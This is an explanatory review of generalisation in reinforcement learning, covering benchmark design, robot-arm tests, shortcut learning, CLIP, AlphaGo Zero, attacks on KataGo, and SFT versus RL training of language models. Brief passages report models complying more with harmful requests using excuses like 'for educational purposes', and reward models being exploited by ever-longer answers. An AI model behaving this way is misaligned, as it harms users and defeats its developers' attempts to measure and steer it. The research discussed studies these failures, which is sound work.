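*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting an algorithm's performance against each hyperparameter. If the curve is flat over a wide range, people can probably use the algorithm on a new problem without much tuning. If it has a narrow peak, they will have to search for the right value.

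Changes that raise an algorithm's best score can also make its performance depend more on the hyperparameters. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, found this effect with several ways of normalising the advantage, which is an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average.

The largest recent study covers offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from fixed records of behaviour. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of processor time. Tuning often changed which algorithm looked best. With settings based on the original papers, the algorithm BCQ scored higher than another, IQL, across 49 datasets, but IQL scored higher after tuning. Different selections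 of datasets also gave conflicting rankings, even when each selection was as large as an established benchmark.

Omi and colleagues found that the importance of the learning rate varied substantially between datasets, so advice about what to tune may not carry over. However, the default settings they derived from some datasets also did well on others, so tuning is not always specific to one task.

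An algorithm can have a good average score and still perform unpredictably on a new problem. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compares two versions of PPO on 160 generated control problems for which the best possible result is known. The versions differed only in the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the network's weights. The variance in how far the agents fell short of the best result was about 2.6 times as large with one optimiser as with the other.

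Unlike the experiments above, *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) trained policies in one physics simulator and tested them in another. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learning rate and discount rate had a large effect on how well the policies transferred. For a simple balancing task, most values worked about equally well. So tuning can affect how well a trained agent generalises even when the reward is unchanged, but tests on the balancing task alone would not have shown this.

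### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues applied to more than 150 tasks, is the best evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always need tuning for each task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of their *Nature* paper, lists one set of hyperparameters for all its benchmarks. For example, the learning rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵ whether the agent receives images or sensor readings, and whether it moves a joystick or a robot's joints.

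One reason algorithms usually need tuning is that tasks produce numbers of very different sizes. A learning rate that suits rewards of around 1 may be far too high for rewards of around 1,000. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. It also rescales returns, so that the same incentive to explore can work for tasks with large and small rewards. The algorithm makes adjustments that a person would otherwise make by hand.

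DreamerV3 is a general algorithm rather than a general agent, because the researchers trained a separate network for each task. Its scores do not show whether any of these networks would still work if its task changed slightly.

DreamerV3's performance also varies between tasks. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 only occasionally finds a diamond in Minecraft. Although the hyperparameters were fixed, other people had already chosen the observations, actions and conditions for ending an episode in most of the benchmarks.

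### Small games as a guide to larger ones

Researchers often test ideas in simplified environments because realistic ones are expensive. *Revisiting Rainbow*, by Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), is the best-known check of whether this works. Rainbow is a version of DQN with six additions that other researchers had proposed separately. One of them, distributional reinforcement learning, predicts the full distribution of returns instead of only the average.

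The original Rainbow experiments used 57 Atari games. Each game took about five days on one graphics processor, and reliable results need at least five runs, so the evidence cost about

57 × 5 × 5 = 1,425 days

of processor time, even without tuning. Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether much cheaper experiments would have led to the same conclusions. They used four classic control tasks, each of which takes less than two hours on an ordinary processor, and MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games. MinAtar keeps most of a game's rules but shrinks the screen to a 10 × 10 grid, with a separate layer for each kind of object. In Breakout, for example, the ball, the paddle and the bricks each have their own layer, so the agent doesn't have to learn to recognise them.

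They added each component to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow. The main conclusion held up, since the combination of all six additions was the best choice overall. There were several exceptions:

- Adding distributional learning alone to DQN sometimes made it worse, for instance in Acrobot and the miniature Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped, as in Mountain Car and the miniature Seaquest. The Atari experiments had not found this.
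- A different way of representing the range of returns made Rainbow worse on the control tasks but better on most of the miniature games.
- M-IQN had set a new record on the full Atari games, but it was little or no better than the algorithm it was based on in either set of small environments.

The small environments also led to a new discovery. DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, which gives less weight to large errors than squared error does. On all nine small tasks, Obando-Ceron and Castro got much better results with squared error. They then tested 60 full Atari games, where squared error with the newer Adam optimiser did far better than the original combination of the Huber loss and the RMSProp optimiser. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to be better, which may be why DQN's creators chose it.

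This is better evidence for small environments than reproducing the Rainbow result, because the researchers didn't know the answer on the full games in advance. But the prediction could easily have failed if they had kept the old optimiser when they moved to the full games, and they might then have concluded that the small tasks were misleading.

A small environment is probably a good guide to larger ones when it keeps the features the question depends on. MinAtar is suitable for studying how an agent should learn from delayed rewards, but less suitable for studying how it should learn to recognise objects, because the grid makes them much easier to recognise. Small environments also take little enough compute that researchers can measure how much results vary between runs. Obando-Ceron and Castro couldn't draw clear conclusions from ten runs per algorithm on the control tasks, so they increased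 the number to 100.

These experiments compare algorithms by training new agents in each environment. They do not test whether an agent trained on the miniature Breakout can play the original. HackAtari does test trained agents on simplified variations, and its results suggest that success in one version of a game poorly predicts success in another.

### The software around the game

Even a standard benchmark can be implemented in different ways. Papers define an algorithm in terms of states, actions, rewards and rules for what happens next, but somebody has to decide what each of these means in software. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows how much these decisions matter in Atari.

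Usually the agent acts only once every four frames, and it sees the last four images it received. Changing either number, or removing joystick movements that have no separate effect in a particular game, can greatly change DQN's performance. Popular software packages also differ in whether, by default, they end an episode when the player loses a life or when the game is over. Because of these differences, two teams can run the same algorithm on the same game and get different scores without either making a mistake.

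The reward usually changes as well. Because some Atari games award single points and others award thousands, the standard software clips every reward to between −1 and 1. An agent then receives the same reward for an action worth 1 point as for one worth 1,000.

Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games. This partly qualifies the result from the small environments, because whether they reproduce a comparison on Atari depends on which games it includes.

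Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing algorithms on another. Researchers used to do this with five tuning games, but now they often tune and test on the same games. Separate sets are better in principle, but the tuning set has to be large and varied enough to represent the rest. Patterson and colleagues got unstable rankings when they tuned on two environments out of six.

### Robot arms that repeat what they practised

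The same problem is now prominent in robotics. LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It was designed to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks, and it has become the most common test for vision-language-action models. Many of these models now succeed at its tasks more than 90% of the time.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores mean much less than they appear to. The usual procedure tests the robot on the tasks it trained on, with the same objects, instructions and surroundings. Only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small for people to notice.

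Some researchers also test several versions of a model and report the best score. *MemoryVLA* (2025) tested its model every 1,000 training steps and reported the highest success rate. With 50 attempts at each task, this probably inflates the result only slightly, and the similarity between training and testing is a much bigger problem.

Zhou and colleagues changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and tested three well-known models without further training. The table shows average success on ten tasks in which the robot has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate.

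| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Positions of objects | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The task itself | 0% | 0% | 1% |

π0.5's average success rate of 20% on new layouts is misleading, because it succeeded at least 90% of the time on two of the ten tasks and at most 12% of the time on the other eight.

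Zhou and colleagues found evidence that the models tolerate new wording because they make little use of the instruction. When the researchers replaced an instruction with meaningless letters, the robot still carried out the original task. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, it picked up the soup although the instruction still asked for salad dressing. The robot had apparently learned to reach for a certain place when it saw a certain scene.

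### Smaller changes and more varied training

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of changes, including the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. Two closely comparable models in the table are OpenVLA-OFT, which learned from demonstrations, and RIPT-VLA, which also used reinforcement learning.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
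| Nothing | 97.1% | 97.5% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 58.3% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 36.7% | 6.6% |
| Instruction | 81.5% | 80.1% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 87.9% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% |

With a changed layout, π0 succeeded 70% of the time in *LIBERO-Plus* but never in the results table from *LIBERO-PRO*. The tests differ in what they change. In *LIBERO-Plus*, a changed layout may only mean extra objects on the table, which π0 mostly ignored. It did much worse when the object it needed had moved. In *LIBERO-PRO*, π0 failed completely once objects had moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how large the changes were.

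Fei and colleagues also gave a version of OpenVLA-OFT more than 20,000 additional demonstrations in varied conditions. Its overall success on the altered tasks rose from 68% to about 80%. Success rose from 56% to 93% when the camera viewpoint changed, but only from 22% to 30% when the starting pose changed. More varied training helps, as it did in CoinRun, but the additional demonstrations included the same kinds of change as the test, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds.

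Newer models do much better. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported a success rate of 87.8% on *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, and π0.5 was 2.1 percentage points behind. ΔWAM succeeded 96.2% of the time with changed starting poses, a test most models had failed a year earlier. It still did worse with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

Improvements can also depend on the network a policy is built from. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new method, JAM, with a baseline on the same 1,506 altered tasks, with one attempt at each. When both used a pretrained network called Ovis-U1, only JAM completed 71 of the tasks with a changed camera, and only the baseline completed nine. With another network, Wan, the numbers were 31 and 28. A researcher who tested only one of these networks could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about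 how much JAM helps with new viewpoints.

The *LIBERO-MOR* benchmark (2026) measures how far each model's performance drops from its score on the unaltered tasks. This separates robustness from basic competence, but like the generalisation gap, the drop is useful only alongside the score itself.

All of these are simulations, so LIBERO is a simplified version of real kitchens and workshops. A model that fails when a simulated bowl moves a short distance will probably have trouble with real bowls too. Success in the simulator is weaker evidence of how a model will do in the real world, because a real robot also has to deal with things the simulator leaves out.

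Reward design can't explain most of these failures. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 learned these tasks by copying demonstrations, without a designed reward, yet OpenVLA's and π0's scores still fell from almost perfect to zero when objects moved. RIPT-VLA used a reward, but its scores fell about as far as OpenVLA-OFT's. A reward can still make some difference once reinforcement learning begins, as it did in SA-VLA.

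## Whether human supervision limits generalisation

The robot models that failed when a bowl moved had learned by copying demonstrations, so critics could blame human supervision instead of the reward. Supervision takes several forms, and each could narrow learning in a different way:

- A label gives the correct answer for an example, such as "cow" for a photograph. It gives no reason for the answer, so a classifier may learn to recognise the grass.
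- A demonstration shows one way to do a task. A system that copies it has no incentive to find a better way, and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.
- A preference is a person's judgement that one output is better than another. A system trained on preferences may go wrong where the judges are mistaken, or on outputs unlike any they compared.

### Labels that several rules can fit

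In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails in more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicates the shape.

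At least three rules fit all the training labels, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The labels were all correct, so a more careful person would have given the same ones. Moving the stars and moons around can fix the problem, as can changing the learner. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used position as a shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture.

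They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

Shortcuts aren't specific to labels. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle had learned only from the game's score.

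### New test sets for old classifiers

People also influence classifiers by choosing between them. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing image classifiers on the same test images from two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so the classifiers' designs might have come to suit those images. To test this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could.

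Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a simple formula predicted a classifier's new accuracy from its old one:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that had scored 70% would get about 57.5% on the new images, and one that had scored 80% would get about 68.6%, so the better classifier loses slightly less. If tuning to the old test images had caused the fall, later classifiers should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning. The ranking also barely changed. The best classifier on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

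This is strong evidence against simple overfitting to the benchmark. Recht and colleagues think the new images were just slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. So how people select images can change a score by more than ten points, even if the images come from the same website and the labels mean the same thing.

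### Whether captions made CLIP robust

CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model, seemed to show that fixed labels had limited how well classifiers generalise. It was trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy on Recht's new test set, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP models also performed better on sketches and on objects photographed from unusual angles.

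However, CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. More accurate classifiers usually do better on changed images too, so the researchers measured effective robustness, which allows for this:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

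Here acc_old and acc_new are the accuracy of classifier f on the original and changed images, and β gives the new accuracy we would expect from an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same original accuracy. Under Recht's formula for β, a classifier that scores 75% on the old test should score about 63% on the new one. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained two networks on these pictures, one with the captions and one with the usual labels. The two were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP models.

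They then did the reverse, starting from about 15 million captioned pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, on which CLIP training does produce a robust model. They pretrained a network with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses no labels or captions and trains the network to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly. They then trained the network to classify 1.7 million of the pictures, which they had labelled by searching the captions for category names.

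| Training on the Flickr pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on changed images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then simple labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness. But networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR's successor or either of two other self-supervised methods had little or none. Training on more varied pictures therefore made classifiers more robust, while learning without labels wasn't enough by itself.

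These networks were much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, and the explanation might not hold at CLIP's scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. But Fang's account is the more convincing one because it rests on comparisons that keep the pictures fixed.

Labels can still limit generalisation indirectly. Someone has to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, which makes a large and varied collection expensive, whereas captions are already on the web. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions helped mainly by making it practical to train on more varied pictures.

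### Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. One of its networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned, starting from random play:

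1. In each position, a network estimates how promising each move is (p) and who is likely to win (v).
2. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, which gives a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves from π for both players until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z, so the next search starts from better estimates.

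After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this mainly to the new algorithm, which was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

The 100–0 result can't isolate the effect of human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Two of the changes each added about 600 Elo points, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, even though the second network was better at predicting experts' moves.

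But the second network only imitated people and never learned from winning and losing. AlphaGo Master, which used human games as well as AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, did much better. It lost to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it also relied on hand-made features. These results establish that a program can reach superhuman strength without human games, but they are weaker evidence that human games limit a program that also learns from its own play.

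AlphaGo Zero's success also involved no change of task. It had a sparse reward for winning at Go, trained on Go and played Go.

### Superhuman programs that lose to strange play

KataGo is a later Go program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learns mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo, which they did in more than 97% of games when it ran at superhuman settings. These programs won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, such as failing to protect a large group of stones connected in a ring, even though they weren't good at Go themselves. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out without a computer's help.

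KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a new version of the attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The lead developer added more of these positions in February 2024, but another attack beat the May version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The attackers won less often than before, so the extra training probably helped, but it didn't remove the weakness.

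The reward isn't at fault here, because a win at Go is exactly what KataGo's designers wanted. The more likely cause is that a program playing against copies of itself rarely meets these positions. Its opponents lack variety, much like those of Pong agents that trained against a single predictable opponent. These experiments didn't compare KataGo with a matching program trained on human games, so they can't show whether human games would have made it more robust.

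### Language models that copy answers or earn rewards

Developers can train a language model further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the example answers they supply more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers it writes itself.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, a model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The researchers also tested changes in appearance, such as red cards after training on black ones. Both methods started from the same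 model and used equal computing power.

| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in pictures, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in pictures, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in pictures, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
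| Navigation in pictures, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The two rows with new directions give the share of correct steps, and the card-game rows give the share of games solved.)

RL improved the model on every test and SFT made it worse. The reward came from a program that checked answers to one task, so critics of task-specific rewards would predict the opposite result.

RL's advantage depended on other parts of the training. One was the number of attempts the model had, since it could revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. In the text version of the card game, RL raised success with the new card values by 6 points with ten attempts, but by only half a point with one. RL also failed completely without some SFT first, because the original model's answers were too long and disorganised for the program to score.

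Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar difference in a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, using either SFT on solutions written by a larger model or RL with a reward for the right answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
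| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both improved reasoning outside mathematics. (The paper prints 60.0 as RL's average for other reasoning, but RL's four individual scores average 51.0.) On tasks that need little reasoning, SFT halved the model's average score, while RL raised it. RL also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words less, which may be why it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

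### Replies that blame the training data

Several later studies trace SFT's failures to the training examples rather than to imitation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban model learned with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the instructions replaced these with the numbers 1 to 4, its success rate fell from 98% to zero.

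The researchers then gave the model the new instructions but scored its answers by the old ones, and it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the instructions that never changed in training. They therefore replaced the commands with random words in each training example. They also tried examples with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results for a Qwen model.

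| Training | Original puzzles | Numbers as commands | Larger puzzles with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT, varied commands and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied commands fixed the problem with new instructions, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The comparison may favour SFT, because the RL models sometimes learned the original task badly. For instance, a Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of the original puzzles.

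In the card game, RL did well even under a new rule, although Lin and colleagues had written the reward by hand for that one game. The reward gave 5 points for a correct formula, 1 point for a formula that used the right numbers but missed the target, and penalties for wrong numbers or invalid formulas. After training, the Qwen model solved 93% of games with the original card values and 82% when jacks, queens and kings all counted as 12.

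Training length also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematical solutions. After one pass through the examples, they found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. With eight passes, performance outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and ended above the original model's, an improvement that a study that stopped early would have missed.

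Ren and colleagues also varied the source of the examples. This table shows scores after eight passes.

| Training examples | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| A model's full reasoning and solutions | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Solutions written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
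| A model's reasoning about a number game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions lowered every score in the table, including mathematics. This is the most direct evidence here that human demonstrations can harm generalisation. But these solutions were short, varied in quality and sometimes left out steps, so the result doesn't show that good human solutions would also have lowered the scores. Although the number game is a narrow task, practice at trying combinations, checking them and going back helped the model with coding and science.

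Some of what transferred was undesirable. After training on full reasoning, the model complied with harmful requests more often, and its reasoning frequently included excuses such as "for educational purposes". The smallest model in the study, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test, so the benefit of good examples also depends on the model's capability.

Most comparisons also give RL far more solutions to learn from. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL, which produced eight attempts at each mathematical question, with ordinary SFT, which used one correct solution. When SFT used as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, it generalised almost as well as RL to other kinds of reasoning. With about 98,000 incorrect solutions added to match RL's total, it did about as well as RL. Incorrect solutions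 may help because they often contain correct steps. The larger collections also included more of the rarer methods, which the models then used on other tasks.

Other studies of language and vision-language models agree that the choice of training examples matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, suggests that poor generalisation after SFT may come from unfavourable training conditions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap between the two methods in vision-language models by filtering the training examples.

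These results don't show that RL is unnecessary, because SFT can pass on much of what another model has already learned through RL. Lin and colleagues took their examples of reasoning from a model they had already trained with RL. Hou and colleagues got their best result, which beat RL, from a mixture in which 90% of the solutions came from an RL-trained model.

Few of these demonstrations came from people, so the dispute is mainly about imitation rather than human supervision. The most consistent finding is that training on varied examples improves generalisation, which again supports the environment explanation.

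### What a reward model learns from preferences

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, no program can check the answer. Developers instead train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common version gives each answer y a score r(y) and treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

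A reward model's scores are well supported only for the kinds of answers people compared. Suppose people compared answers of 100 to 500 words and usually preferred the longer one because it was more complete. A reward model could fit these choices by adding a point for every 100 words. A language model trained to maximise the score would then learn to write answers of 3,000 words, even though the comparisons contain no evidence about answers that long. Similarly, Alice's tests in inverse reward design contained no evidence about lava.

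Zeng, Huang and colleagues saw something similar in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) when they used a reward model on open-ended questions. The answers grew longer during training, but the reasoning before them did not. The researchers added a penalty that started when the answer was 512 tokens (short pieces of text) longer than the reasoning and reached its maximum at 2,048. They also added a penalty for long answers in general. Each could subtract up to 2 points from a reward model score between −5 and 5.

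Their observation doesn't show whether the reward model failed because the long answers were unlike its training data or because it had scored longer answers higher from the start. In either case, the researchers used hand-written reward terms to correct a reward learned from human preferences, so more reward design was part of the solution, as it was in Kangaroo.

### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

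The AlphaGo Zero paper warned that expert data may limit the performance of systems trained on it. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton extended the argument to human judgement. If people reward an agent's actions by how good they look, before anyone knows the consequences, the agent can't discover a strategy that people undervalue. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn more from the measured consequences of their actions.

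The argument that human supervision limits generalisation is persuasive when people have to approve each step, but less so when they judge results. A Go teacher who rewarded only sensible-looking moves would have discouraged some of AlphaGo Zero's best ones. But people can recognise a good result without knowing how to achieve it, just as a weaker player can see that AlphaGo Zero won.

Somebody also has to decide which consequences to measure. The rules of Go determine who has won, but few other tasks have such a clear measure of success. In Eureka's running experiment, most viewers preferred the slower robot, judging it on something that the measure of speed had left out.

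A limit on skill is also different from poor generalisation. KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but it can still lose to an amateur who knows a strategy that exploits its weaknesses.

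## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on narrow tasks

Developers often reward language models for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem or code that has to pass tests. Critics of task-specific rewards have adapted their argument to this kind of training, saying that a model may become excellent at tasks with checkable results but improve little at anything else.

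### Training on one maths problem

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained models on questions like this one: if the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 form a four-digit number in a random order, what is the probability that the number is odd? It is odd unless it ends in 2, so the answer is 3/4. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, a piece of typesetting code that a program can easily find. A common form of training then works as follows:

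1. The model writes several answers to the question. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program called a verifier compares each boxed result with 3/4. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network's weights so that every word in the above-average answers becomes slightly more probable, and every word in the below-average answers slightly less.

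In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the third step calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model can therefore improve only on problems it already solves some of the time.

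(Yin and colleagues used PPO, which needs only one answer per question because a second network estimates the expected reward. Both algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of a word.)

This verifiable reward is sparse and very close to the task metric. The same rule works for every maths question with a known answer, so designers don't have to tune a formula for each problem, as they do for robots. The rule ignores the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right answer by mistake earns the full reward. It also needs a reference answer, which most requests to a chatbot don't have. The training is narrow mainly because it is limited to questions with reference answers.

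### Sutskever's two explanations

Sutskever gave his version of the critique in November 2025, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did so well on difficult evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, and then brings back the first when the user complains. He offered two possible explanations:

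- Reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused".
- Developers may build training environments that resemble the evaluations. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning somebody has to decide what to build. Sutskever had heard that every company has a team producing new environments, and he thought these teams inadvertently take inspiration from the tests on which they want the next model to look good.

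The second explanation works only if models also generalise poorly. If training on programming contests made a model good at all programming, the contests' resemblance to the test would hardly matter.

Patel replied that developers have two options. They can add more environments, so that a model also practises designing good applications, or they can look for a method that lets a model learn more from each environment, so that contest practice improves its judgement about code in general.

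Sutskever answered with an analogy about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like the first. When Patel asked what makes the second student better, Sutskever said that some people just have "it", so the analogy doesn't explain the difference.

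Sutskever presented no data, and his account of what companies do was second-hand. Several experiments do bear on his explanations, though.

### The same model with different questions and rewards

Developers usually pair maths questions with a verifier and chat questions with a reward model. If the two kinds of training give different results, either the questions or the reward could be the cause. To separate the two, Yin and colleagues started every run from the same small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained it with the same algorithm on 5,000 questions. The questions came from maths competitions, a web collection that covers many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came from a verifier or a reward model, which scores the whole reply without seeing a reference answer.

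The table shows scores on 500 maths problems (MATH500), a set of programming tasks (HumanEval) and a test of conversation (AlpacaEval 2). The conversation score is the percentage of replies that a language model judge rates above GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

| Questions | Reward | Maths | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
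| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

(Chat questions have no reference answers, so there is no run that combines them with a verifier.)

The choice of training questions and reward made little difference to maths and programming scores. On a 500-problem test, the model trained on chat came within three problems of the model trained on maths. Maths training, which included almost no programming, raised the programming score by 24 points. This is evidence against the idea that a task-specific reward produces a task-specific model. Training on maths had some advantage on AIME, a much harder competition, where the model trained on maths with the verifier averaged 14.3% and the one trained on chat averaged 11.7%, up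 from 7.7%.

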